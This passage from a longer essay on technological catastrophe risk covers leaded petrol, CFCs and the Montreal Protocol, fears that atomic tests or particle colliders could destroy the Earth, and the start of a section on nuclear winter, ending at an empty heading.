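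Patterson and his colleagues then measured the lead in old Greenland snow and ice. Snow from the mid-1960s held about 200 times as much lead as ice from around 800 BC, and the steepest rise had come after 1940. Exhaust from American and European cars was reaching the Arctic, so the harm was not entirely local. But most of the lead settled near the roads, and most of the danger to health was there too, so Mokyr's label seems roughly right.

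The argument continued after Patterson's results. He lost research contracts, and in 1971 the National Research Council left him off its panel on airborne lead. Lead was first removed from American petrol because it ruins catalytic converters, which manufacturers fitted from the 1975 model year to meet new smog limits. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) therefore made filling stations stock unleaded fuel. The EPA also ordered cuts in lead on health grounds, and Ethyl sued. In 1976 a federal appeals court ruled by five votes to four that the agency could act on a significant risk without first proving actual harm, which reversed Kehoe's rule, at least for petrol.

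The proof came after the government began taking lead out of petrol. Between 1976 and 1980 the average American's blood lead fell by 37 per cent, closely in step with the lead in petrol. The cuts were in effect an experiment, one that fifty years of selling leaded petrol had made impossible. In 1979 the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman reported that children with more lead in their milk teeth did worse on intelligence tests.

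The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996 and Britain followed in 2000, but more than a hundred countries were still using it in 2002, when the UN Environment Programme began a campaign against it. Innospec, the last big manufacturer of the lead additive, pleaded guilty in 2010 to bribing officials in Indonesia and Iraq to keep buying it. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for road vehicles, used up its stocks in July 2021. Small piston-engined aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

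*Half of US Population Exposed to Adverse Lead Levels in Early Childhood* (McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, 2022) estimates that Americans alive in 2015 had lost 824 million IQ points to lead, an average of 2.6 points each. People born in the late 1960s lost about 6 points. The total could easily be off by a good deal. There was little blood data before national surveys began in 1976, so the researchers estimated earlier exposure from petrol sales, and some of the lead in people's blood came from paint and pipes. A loss of 2 or 3 points is too small for a parent or doctor to notice in one child, which is a large part of why the harm went on for so long.

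For the children exposed, the harm is irreversible. Blood lead levels drop within months when exposure stops, but there is no good evidence that the lost ability comes back. Lead also stays in the soil. Eléonore Resongles and colleagues estimated in 2021 that up to 40 per cent of the lead in London's airborne particles still came from petrol burned in the twentieth century.

### How CFCs destroy ozone

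Refrigerators in the 1920s used ammonia, methyl chloride or sulphur dioxide, and leaks sometimes killed whole families. In 1928 General Motors asked Midgley to find a safer refrigerant. CFCs do not burn and are not poisonous at ordinary concentrations, and in 1930 he showed this to an audience of chemists by inhaling some and blowing out a candle with it. This was a fairer demonstration of safety than washing his hands in tetraethyl lead. CFCs almost certainly saved lives by replacing the older refrigerants in home kitchens.

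Their stability is what makes them dangerous higher up. As NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* explains, CFCs drift around the lower atmosphere for decades without reacting with anything. They eventually reach the stratosphere, the layer above about 10 to 15 kilometres, where ozone absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn and skin cancer. Ozone is a molecule of three oxygen atoms. Above most of it, the ultraviolet is strong enough to break a CFC molecule and free a chlorine atom:

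CF₂Cl₂ + ultraviolet → CF₂Cl + Cl

The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

The chlorine monoxide (ClO) then meets a loose oxygen atom, which there are plenty of at that height:

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Together, the last two steps turn an ozone molecule and an oxygen atom into two molecules of ordinary oxygen and release the chlorine atom, which can then repeat the cycle. A single chlorine atom can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules before it leaves the stratosphere, so a gas that makes up less than a billionth of the air can damage the ozone layer.

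Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists in California, published this mechanism in *Nature* in June 1974. James Lovelock had found CFCs all over the Atlantic, in amounts that roughly matched all that industry had ever released, and Molina and Rowland asked where the gas would end up. They soon estimated, before anyone had measured any loss, that continued production at the 1972 rate would eventually destroy 7 to 13 per cent of the ozone layer.

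The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978 anyway. This was easy because other propellants were cheap and many customers had already switched. For other uses of CFCs, industry took Kehoe's position. DuPont, the largest producer, promised in newspaper advertisements in 1975 that it would stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs were harming health through the ozone layer. For a while the evidence got weaker. As chemists revised their reaction rates, the US National Academy of Sciences cut its estimate of the eventual ozone loss from 16.5 per cent in 1979 to 2–4 per cent in 1984. DuPont shelved most of its work on substitutes, and by the mid-1980s world production was growing again.

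### The hole over Antarctica

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone above their station at Halley was falling sharply every spring. Their records went back to 1957, so they knew the normal levels. A NASA satellite had recorded the same drop, but the processing software had flagged the readings as probable errors because they were so low.

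Scientists measure ozone in Dobson units, a hundred of which equal a layer of ozone one millimetre thick at ground level. Nobody had observed less than 220 units before 1979. According to NASA, the lowest reading over Antarctica was 194 in 1979, 154 in 1983 and 124 in 1985. It fell below 100 in 1991 and reached 73, the lowest on record, in September 1994.

Nobody had predicted this. Molina and Rowland's cycle works mostly at around 40 kilometres, and it needs loose oxygen atoms, which are scarce at the height where the hole appeared. Lower down, most chlorine sits harmlessly in two compounds, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate. Over Antarctica in winter, however, a ring of strong winds, the polar vortex, keeps the air cold enough for thin clouds to form, and the two compounds react on the surfaces of the cloud particles:

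HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

When the sun returns in spring, it splits the Cl₂ into chlorine atoms. These destroy ozone as before, but now the ClO molecules combine in pairs. Sunlight breaks up each pair and releases both chlorine atoms, so the cycle doesn't need loose oxygen atoms. Because it depends on two ClO molecules meeting, doubling the ClO makes the cycle run about four times as fast, which helps explain how a slow build-up of chlorine could open a hole within a few years.

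The 1974 warning was right about the chemicals but wrong about the height, place, season and speed of the ozone loss. It was good enough to act on, but anyone relying on the forecast of 2 to 4 per cent would have been unprepared for how severe the loss was.

On 16 September 1987, NASA flew an aircraft into the Antarctic polar vortex and found that ozone dropped just where chlorine monoxide (ClO) rose. That settled the cause of the ozone hole for most scientists. Governments signed a treaty to limit CFCs in Montreal the same day. They had negotiated it largely based on the older theory of ozone depletion, and had agreed to leave the hole out of the discussions until someone could explain it.

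### A treaty that governments could tighten

The Montreal Protocol was weak at first. Rich countries had to freeze their use of CFCs at the 1986 level and halve it by the end of the century. Poorer countries could wait another ten years. CFCs stay in the air for 50 to 100 years, so halving emissions would only have slowed the build-up of chlorine.

The useful part of the treaty was its procedure. Expert panels must review the science at least every four years. If the evidence points to greater harm, the parties can bring forward the deadlines for chemicals the treaty already covers. They try for consensus, but a two-thirds majority is enough, with some extra conditions to protect each bloc. The decision binds every party after about six months, without new ratification. Only adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which each country has to ratify. The parties can also restrict trade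 with countries that stay out.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol used the procedure quickly. In March 1988 a NASA-led panel reported that ozone was also thinning over the northern mid-latitudes, where most of the signatories' voters lived, and within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. In 1990 the parties replaced the 50 per cent cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for rich countries to 1996. They also set up a fund to pay poorer countries' costs, and those countries ended production in 2010. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that runs the treaty, 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances are no longer used.

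This was trial and error on a global scale, and it worked because governments could start with a cut that was too small, discover the mistake, and correct it. They could do so because the damage from a few extra years of emissions was tolerable and would eventually heal.

### How long the repair takes

The amount of ozone-depleting gas in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that it has since fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole. The 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic.

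The executive summary of the next ozone assessment has been published, and the core report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). In November 2026, NASA projected that the Antarctic ozone layer would recover in the 2070s. Projected recovery dates have slipped before. Live Science's *Climate Success Story* reported that Paul Newman, a NASA atmospheric scientist, once told a conference that ozone would return to its 1980 level by 2032.

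One cause of delay is the treaty's exemption for ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up in making other chemicals. The exemption was based on the assumption that only 0.5 per cent of the amount produced would leak. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) argue in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that these leaks are slowing the repair. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that the leaks and debris from spacecraft could together delay it by as much as ten years. From about 2013, somebody in eastern China was also making thousands of tonnes of banned CFC-11 a year, until researchers traced it using monitoring stations in Korea and Japan and production stopped. So far, Bostrom has been right that a ban on ozone-destroying chemicals can be imperfect and still be good enough.

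The size of the ozone hole in a single year proves little about recovery, because it also depends on the weather. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, mainly because of an unusually strong polar vortex, while unusual weather made the 2019 hole the smallest since 1982. The 2026 hole covered 27 million square kilometres at its widest. Newman estimated that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles (10 to 20 per cent) larger with the chlorine levels of 2000 (NOAA, 2026).

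The harm is therefore reversible in about a human lifetime, though not for people who got skin cancer in the meantime. The warming caused by carbon dioxide, by contrast, lasts for a thousand years or more.

### The world without the treaty

Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, simulated a world that never regulated CFCs. In their climate model, chemistry, sunlight and winds affect one another, so ozone loss cools the stratosphere, the cooling shifts the winds, and the winds move the remaining ozone. They assumed that production of ozone-depleting chemicals grew by 3 per cent a year, doubling about every 23 years, and ran the model to 2065.

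In the simulation, the world had lost 17 per cent of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67 per cent by 2065, when the polar ozone holes lasted all year. Summer levels of the ultraviolet radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled at northern mid-latitudes by 2060.

*What would have happened to the ozone layer* describes a scenario in which emissions grow smoothly, yet ozone in the tropical lower stratosphere stays steady until about 2053 and then falls close to zero by 2058. Stronger upward winds would have gradually cooled the air there until reactions like those in the Antarctic could start. Someone monitoring only that layer would have seen nothing wrong for decades before the collapse.

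The simulation isn't a realistic forecast, because it assumes that nobody reacts for most of a century. People would surely have acted once they were getting sunburnt within minutes. But the gases would have stayed in the air for decades after production stopped, so a society that waited for the harm to become obvious, as the United States did with lead, would have had to live with a damaged ozone layer into the twenty-second century.

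### Bromine, and how much was luck

Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, said in his Nobel lecture that the damage could have been worse if the chemical industry had based its refrigerants and sprays on bromine instead of chlorine. Crutzen estimated that a bromine atom destroys about 100 times as much ozone as a chlorine atom, and more recent assessments put the ratio at about 60. The ratio is high because sunlight soon breaks apart the harmless compounds that bromine forms, so bromine can destroy ozone without polar clouds or a polar spring.

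Crutzen thought that if industry had developed bromine compounds instead of CFCs, there would have been a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in all seasons during the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to identify the cause or had the instruments to measure it. Nobody had considered what chlorine or bromine might do in the atmosphere before the early 1970s. He concluded that "mankind has been extremely lucky."

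Brominated gases seem unlikely to me to have become the default in fridges and spray cans, but nothing in the chemistry ruled them out, and no one choosing a refrigerant in 1928 would have thought to ask about ozone. Chlorine was the natural choice because bromine is much scarcer and more expensive. However, an industry using bromine could have done the same damage at one-sixtieth the size, and a bromine industry existed. Leaded petrol needed a bromine compound to stop lead from fouling the engine, and Midgley himself worked on extracting bromine from seawater. Manufacturers later sold brominated gases called halons for fire extinguishers, and these were stable enough to reach the stratosphere.

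Luck also helped with the warning. The first severe damage appeared over a continent with almost no inhabitants, at a station where people had been measuring ozone since 1957 for other reasons. Lovelock's detector, which made it possible to detect the CFCs, was less than twenty years old. With chlorine, people also happened to have several decades to find the problem. The response owed less to chance. Molina and Rowland went looking for a problem that nobody had reported, several governments acted before anyone had measured a loss, and the negotiators wrote a treaty that they could correct. Even so, Richard Stolarski, one of Newman's co-authors, told NASA Earth Observatory that he had not expected it to work as well as it did.

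### Why lead lasted longer

| | Leaded petrol | CFCs |
|---|---|---|
| In use from | 1923 | 1930s |
| Public warning | 1925 | 1974 |
| End in the United States | 1996 (road vehicles) | 1996 (production, with small exemptions) |
| End worldwide | 2021 (road vehicles) | 2010 (production, with small exemptions) |

Producers' interests explain why CFCs were phased out more easily than leaded petrol. The usual explanation is that CFCs had substitutes and only a few producers, but leaded petrol had even fewer producers and had a substitute, alcohol, from the start. CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue, the original patents had expired long before, and DuPont could expect to sell the replacements at a higher price. Ethyl's main product was lead, and the profits from alcohol would have gone to someone else. Having few producers makes an agreement easier if they have something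 else to sell, but if they don't, they have both the money and the motive to defend the product.

The replacements caused new problems, which Mokyr calls a bite-back effect. The hydrofluorocarbons that replaced CFCs do not deplete the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments agreed to cut them as well, under the treaty that phased out CFCs.

The evidence was also stronger for CFCs, and no company controlled it. Any well-equipped laboratory could test the chemistry, and public agencies took the measurements. Halley's records supplied a baseline for ozone, which Kehoe never had for lead. After Bayway, the damage from lead was a loss of a few IQ points per child across millions of children, while anybody could look at a satellite map of the ozone hole. It is therefore a little misleading to call lead the visible harm and CFCs the invisible one.

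Mokyr's point about collective action still partly holds, since the treaty needed trade restrictions and a fund to get every country to join. But the incentive to leave the work to others was weak. Scott Barrett's *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) cites EPA estimates from the 1980s that the United States would gain more than $1 trillion, mostly from avoided cancer deaths, by cutting CFCs even if it acted alone, at a cost of about $21 billion. Few countries would gain so much relative to the cost by cutting carbon dioxide alone.

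The global reach of the harm from CFCs may have helped the phase-out. CFCs made in any country thin the ozone layer over everyone, so rich countries had a selfish reason to pay for conversions in poor ones, and they still do. In November 2026 the parties agreed on 695 million dollars for the next three years, about half of it left over from earlier contributions, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Lead from Algerian cars mostly harmed Algerians, and no treaty required other governments to help. Both products left the American market in the same year, but leaded petrol stayed on sale elsewhere eleven years longer than CFCs.

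## The first atomic test and particle colliders

Governments had time to tighten the Montreal Protocol after they signed it. But a handful of physics experiments have raised fears that a single run could destroy all life on Earth, leaving no time for corrections. Physicists therefore had to judge the danger beforehand, mostly on paper.

### Setting fire to the air

In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project, realised that a nuclear explosion would be hotter than anything in the Earth's history. Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei release energy if they collide hard enough to fuse. Teller wondered whether a bomb could start fusion in the air around it, producing heat that would spread the reaction around the world. The hydrogen in seawater raised a similar worry. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) reports that Robert Oppenheimer, who later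 ran the Los Alamos laboratory, told his superior and ordered further calculations.

A fire spreads only if the burning material produces heat faster than it loses it. The physicists therefore compared how fast fusion would release energy in hot air with how fast the air would lose energy by radiation at each temperature. Most of the loss comes from electrons, which gain energy in collisions with nuclei and then give off X-rays. Air lets most of these X-rays through, so their energy escapes instead of heating the air next to the fireball.

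Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the calculation in a Los Alamos report dated August 1946, a year after the first atomic test, although the physicists had satisfied themselves before the test. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three assumed that the nuclei fused every time they touched. Even with that assumption, the energy losses were always greater than the gains. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that "no self-propagating chain of nuclear reactions is likely to be started".

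The safety factor, the ratio of energy losses to gains, fell as the temperature rose, to about 1.6 at a little over 100 billion degrees. But no bomb then under consideration could have made the air that hot. X-rays leaving a very large fireball would also collide with hot electrons and carry off still more energy.

Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, points out that the three physicists mentioned a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way. They also wanted further work because their argument was complex and had little experimental support.

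The Trinity test in July 1945 did not ignite the atmosphere. That settled the question for a bomb of about 20 kilotons, but not for the much larger bombs that Teller wanted to build. Physicists could not use a small explosion to produce a harmless version of the disaster, because below the ignition point the reaction dies out. They could, however, measure some of the inputs to the calculation in a laboratory.

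### Three in a million

The often-repeated claim that the project's leaders accepted a three-in-a-million chance of destroying the world comes from an interview with Arthur Compton, who had been Oppenheimer's superior, published by the novelist Pearl Buck in 1959. She reported that Compton had decided not to proceed if the chance of a global catastrophe proved greater than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths.

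The source of Compton's figure is unclear. Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, found no probability in the 1946 report and no way to derive one from it. In 2000, through an intermediary, he asked Hans Bethe, who had worked on the original problem, where the figure came from. Bethe thought that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large".

Kent infers that Compton probably did give the three-in-a-million figure, because he never corrected Buck's account. This is weak evidence, since Compton died three years later and may not have thought a Sunday magazine worth correcting. Inside Science also quotes a much stricter view from the same period of the project: "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. The two statements are consistent only if a three-in-a-million chance counts as no risk.

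Fear of Germany could have led the project's leaders to accept a much higher risk. Bostrom imagines that the calculations had shown a 1 per cent chance of ignition and that resolving the doubt would have taken ten more years. He thinks the leaders might still have tested the bomb, for fear that Hitler would get one first.

### Castle Bravo

Nine years after Trinity, American weapon designers made a serious mistake in a similar calculation. On 1 March 1954, they detonated a hydrogen bomb in the Marshall Islands in the Castle Bravo test. They had predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, but the actual yield was 15 megatons, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

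The fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers expected lithium-6 to produce tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily, and assumed lithium-7 would contribute nothing. But the fast neutrons in the explosion also split lithium-7, which released tritium and another neutron. According to Bostrom, the lithium-7 contributed more energy than the lithium-6. Fallout poisoned people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

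Bravo's yield was two and a half times the prediction. An error of that size in the ignition calculation would have exceeded its safety factor of 1.6. That doesn't mean the atmosphere came close to igniting, because the factor was already based on exaggerated assumptions and a temperature that no bomb could reach. Bravo's designers were estimating the most likely yield, while Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were calculating an upper limit on the danger. An upper limit protects much better against misjudging a reaction that the calculation includes than against leaving one out, as Bravo's designers did.

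Bostrom considers it lucky that the physicists got the ignition calculation right and the yield calculation wrong. He calls the imaginary case in which they got the ignition calculation wrong instead "Castle Bravissimo", and uses it to introduce a category of accidental devastation.

### The Brookhaven collider

The next scare of this kind came in 1999, when Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. A reader of *Scientific American* asked whether it might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek tried to reassure readers, replying that this was not credible, but he added that the collider might conceivably produce something called a strangelet. He also called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but newspapers were soon asking whether the collider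 was safe. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), by the legal scholar Eric Johnson, recounts the episode.

A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter containing many strange quarks, which ordinary matter lacks. A positively charged strangelet would become surrounded by electrons and sit harmlessly in whatever it landed in. A negatively charged one would attract atomic nuclei, which are positively charged. If it absorbed them, stayed negative and kept growing, it could eventually consume the Earth and leave a ball about 100 metres in radius.

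Brookhaven asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the danger. Their *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Jaffe, Busza and colleagues) lists four conditions, all of which would have to hold for a strangelet to be dangerous. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it would have to last long enough, the stable lumps would have to be negatively charged, and the collider would have to be able to make them. The physicists thought each condition unlikely.

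They also considered whether the collider could disturb empty space. Some theories allow the vacuum to be only temporarily stable, in which case a violent enough collision could tip it into a lower-energy state. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

To check such fears without relying entirely on theory, physicists mainly look at cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been colliding with things for billions of years. An earlier calculation had found about 10⁴⁷ collisions comparable to RHIC's in the part of the universe from which effects could have reached the Earth. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ in ten years. If such collisions could destroy the vacuum, one of them would almost certainly have done it already. The Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield it, has also survived an immense number of collisions between heavy nuclei.

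The Moon's survival under cosmic rays is less reassuring about strangelets. When a cosmic ray hits the Moon, the products fly off at high speed, and a fast strangelet would probably break up in its next collision. RHIC's beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could emerge almost at rest and survive. In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) therefore considered cosmic rays that collide head-on in space. Any slow strangelets from those collisions would gather in the gas that forms new stars and later destroy the stars in explosions resembling supernovae. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per thousand years in each galaxy, which limits how often this can happen.

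From that they calculated a maximum risk of about 2 in a billion for each year of running RHIC. This argument also had a gap. Jaffe and colleagues noted that a strangelet might decay after a fraction of a second, which would be long enough to do damage in a laboratory but not to reach a star. They said their own case rested ultimately on theory, with the astronomical evidence as extra support.

### How small is small enough?

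Dar and colleagues took their result to mean that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". Kent pointed out that this was a mistake. A risk of 2 in a billion a year gives about a 63 per cent chance of destroying the Earth at some point in 500 million years. Their result shows only that an early disaster is unlikely.

He also multiplied the ten-year maximum, 2 in 100 million, by the 6 billion people then alive:

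0.00000002 × 6,000,000,000 = 120 deaths

Kent argued that no government would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people, so the calculation alone could not justify running it. The most cautious figure that Jaffe and colleagues derived from the Moon's survival corresponds to 60,000 deaths. The first version of their review described a limit of about one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", but they removed the remark after Kent criticised it.

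De Rújula called it "absurd" to multiply the upper limit on the risk by the world's population. He was right that a limit is not an estimate and that the true risk could well be zero. Kent accepts this, and says the risk is exactly zero if current theory is correct. But anyone who offers a limit as sufficient reassurance has to be willing to go ahead even if the risk is that high.

Kent based his limit on British nuclear waste policy, which did not allow a risk above one in a million a year of killing about five people. Scaling this up to the world's population, he arrived at a maximum risk of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year for destroying the world, and far less if future generations count. Some people at Brookhaven and CERN, the European physics laboratory, preferred to compare the risk with that of a huge asteroid impact, about one in a billion a year. Kent rejected this comparison because he thought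 an unavoidable natural danger does not justify adding an avoidable one. His standard is consistent, but so strict that it is unclear how anyone could show that an experiment meets it.

### Evidence from having survived

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, found a further flaw in the cosmic-ray argument when RHIC had been running for five years. Even if cosmic accidents destroyed most planets, all observers would live on planets that had survived. The Earth's survival is therefore much weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

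They looked for evidence without this bias. The other planets of the solar system have not turned into strange matter, and many stars are very old. These observations can't rule out frequent vacuum decay, which would arrive at the speed of light and kill observers at the moment they could first see it. For vacuum decay, they used the Earth's age. If the vacuum often decayed, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before their region was destroyed. The Earth formed fairly late, about 9 billion years after the Big Bang, so they concluded that natural catastrophes of this kind happen less than about once per billion years in any one place. Because they took natural collisions to be at least 1,000 times likelier than accelerators to cause a disaster, they put the accelerator risk below 10⁻¹² a year.

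Kent objected in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* that the argument from the Earth's age fails for most of the dangers. An asteroid can't destroy a planet that hasn't formed yet, so frequent impacts would not favour early planets over late ones. Vacuum decay is the exception because it would also prevent later planets from forming. Kent added that the factor of 1,000 could be as low as 10 on cautious assumptions, and that a risk of 10⁻¹² was not "reassuringly small" in any case. Among people alive at the time, that risk amounts to 0.006 expected deaths a year, far fewer than 120 but still above the limit he had derived from nuclear waste.

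### Black holes at CERN

By the time CERN was completing the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the question of whether a collider could make black holes had returned. When Wilczek, a leading expert, dismissed black holes in 1999, he assumed that gravity is extremely weak between particles. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) reports that advances in string theory undermined this part of his safety argument within a few years. If space has extra dimensions, gravity might be strong enough at tiny distances for the LHC to make microscopic black holes.

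*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) gives several arguments that tiny black holes made at the LHC would be harmless, each meant to hold if the one before it fails. Theory predicts that they would evaporate almost at once, although nobody has observed this. If they didn't evaporate, most would carry an electric charge. The Earth would have stopped charged black holes made by cosmic rays, and billions would have accumulated inside it without doing any harm. If the black holes neither evaporated nor carried a charge, fast ones made by cosmic rays could pass straight through the Earth, while slow ones from the LHC might stay. But white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop even the fast ones, and these stars have survived for a very long time.

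Ellis and colleagues estimated that cosmic-ray collisions had already carried out the equivalent of about 100,000 complete Large Hadron Collider programmes on the Earth, and about 10³¹ across the visible universe. They concluded that there was no basis for any conceivable threat from the collider.

### When the safety argument is wrong

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, one of the LHC reviewers, once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is that reliable. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how to take this into account. Let X be the catastrophe and let A mean that the safety argument is sound. Then:

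P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

The probability of catastrophe is the sum of two parts. The first is the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument is sound, multiplied by the chance that it is sound. The second is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance that it is flawed. A safety report gives only the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound, P(X|A).

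Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a one in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The total is:

(0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

The total risk is then one in a million, a thousand times the reported risk. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong, so lowering the report's own figure would hardly change the total.

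The chance that a safety argument is flawed is probably higher than one in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. The supernova argument for RHIC's safety has about 30 steps, and an error rate of one in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3 per cent chance of at least one mistake. The theory behind an argument can also be wrong. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody knew then that radioactivity was heating it.

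One could object that the last figure, the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, is invented. Ord and colleagues agree that nobody really knows it, but reply that anyone who accepts the report's figure is also guessing, because they assume this chance is small enough to ignore. The table shows how small it would have to be with the other two numbers unchanged.

| Risk if the argument is flawed | Overall risk |
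|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion |

To keep the overall risk near one in a billion, someone would have to show that the experiment was very safe even if the main safety argument failed. This reply seems right, but it does not support any particular number. A flaw in a safety argument is not evidence of danger, and people may still have other reasons for thinking the experiment safe. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the argument for RHIC, their upper bound on the risk was lower than the old one. For strangelets to be dangerous, four unlikely things would still have to be true, even if the supernova count were wrong.

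The formula could also seem to forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no known way it could, so *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to be fatal. Colliders are different because physicists had described specific, if improbable, ways they could destroy the world.

"Probing the Improbable" supposed that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the Large Hadron Collider, and that the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The chance of disaster if the argument was flawed would then have to be below 0.15 per cent. The paper argued that nobody had justified such a low figure and called for more analysis before the collider started. CERN switched it on in September 2008. Its safe operation since then is reassuring, although a disaster would have left nobody to report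 it.

### Who has to prove it

Kehoe had made the critics of leaded petrol prove that it was harmful. The philosopher Huw Price argues that when the possible damage is extreme, those who want to dismiss the danger have more to prove, because wrongly dismissing it would do far more harm than wrongly investigating it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price 2023), a response to commentators who dismissed the risk of human extinction from artificial intelligence, sets out the rule that the worse a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

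His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. NASA's managers had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of one in 100,000 per launch, while its engineers put the actual risk at about one in 100. NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles, so the engineers' estimate was about right. Nobody can settle such a disagreement by counting failures when the experiment could destroy the Earth.

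Price's rule is for deciding which risks deserve attention, not what to ban. Investigating the strangelet risk took a few physicists some months. Stopping the collider would have been a much greater loss and would have needed a stronger reason.

Physicists could rely on theory instead of trial and error for the bomb test and the colliders because the relevant physics was unusually well tested and they could check it in several ways. Colliders also have the rare advantage that similar collisions have been happening in space for billions of years. The checks were not completely independent, since even this cosmic-ray argument needs theory to show that the natural collisions are similar enough. A safety argument based on theory is also no more reliable than the theory, and Castle Bravo showed that experts can overlook a reaction in a subject they know well. Tegmark and Bostrom warned that their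 limit does not cover disasters that only new technology makes possible, such as nuclear war or engineered microorganisms.

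## Nuclear arsenals

People's knowledge of nuclear war comes from the two fairly small bombs dropped on Japan, about 2,000 tests, some frightening mistakes and computer models. Physicists could use natural collisions in space to check the safety of colliders, but no natural event has set fire to hundreds of cities in one day.

The local harm of nuclear weapons has been obvious since August 1945. The Hiroshima bomb killed perhaps 140,000 people by the end of that year through blast, burns and radiation, and the Nagasaki bomb killed about 70,000. But nobody worked out what the smoke from burning cities might do to people on other continents until the early 1980s, when the world already had about 60,000 warheads.

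### Forty years to notice the smoke

Scientists had been looking for global effects all along. At first they worried about radioactive fallout, and in the 1970s about ozone loss. In a 1975 study of large nuclear wars, summarised in Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War*, the US National Academy of Sciences considered irreversible environmental damage possible but overlooked the smoke. For a war of 10,000 megatons, Atomic Archive gives the estimated ozone loss as 30 to 70 per cent over the northern hemisphere, with recovery in about 3 to 10 years.

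Evidence about smoke from burning cities predates the atomic bomb. In July 1943 British bombers started a firestorm in Hamburg, and its smoke rose 9 to 12 kilometres, about as high as the bottom of the stratosphere. That figure comes from the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress ordered.

Paul Crutzen was studying how a nuclear war would affect the ozone layer when he and John Birks predicted in 1982 that smoke from burning forests could dim the sun for months, as Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) recounts. Richard Turco, an atmospheric scientist, realised that the dimming could also cause severe cold, and he coined the term *nuclear winter*. He, the astronomer Carl Sagan and three NASA scientists published their calculations in December 1983. Sagan (1983) complained that some policymakers had until then dismissed as alarmist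 any claims that nuclear war might cause extinction.

The superpowers built most of their nuclear weapons before anyone had identified what may be their deadliest effect. This is a discouraging precedent for relying on foresight, because thousands of capable scientists had studied the weapons for decades.

### From burning cities to failed harvests

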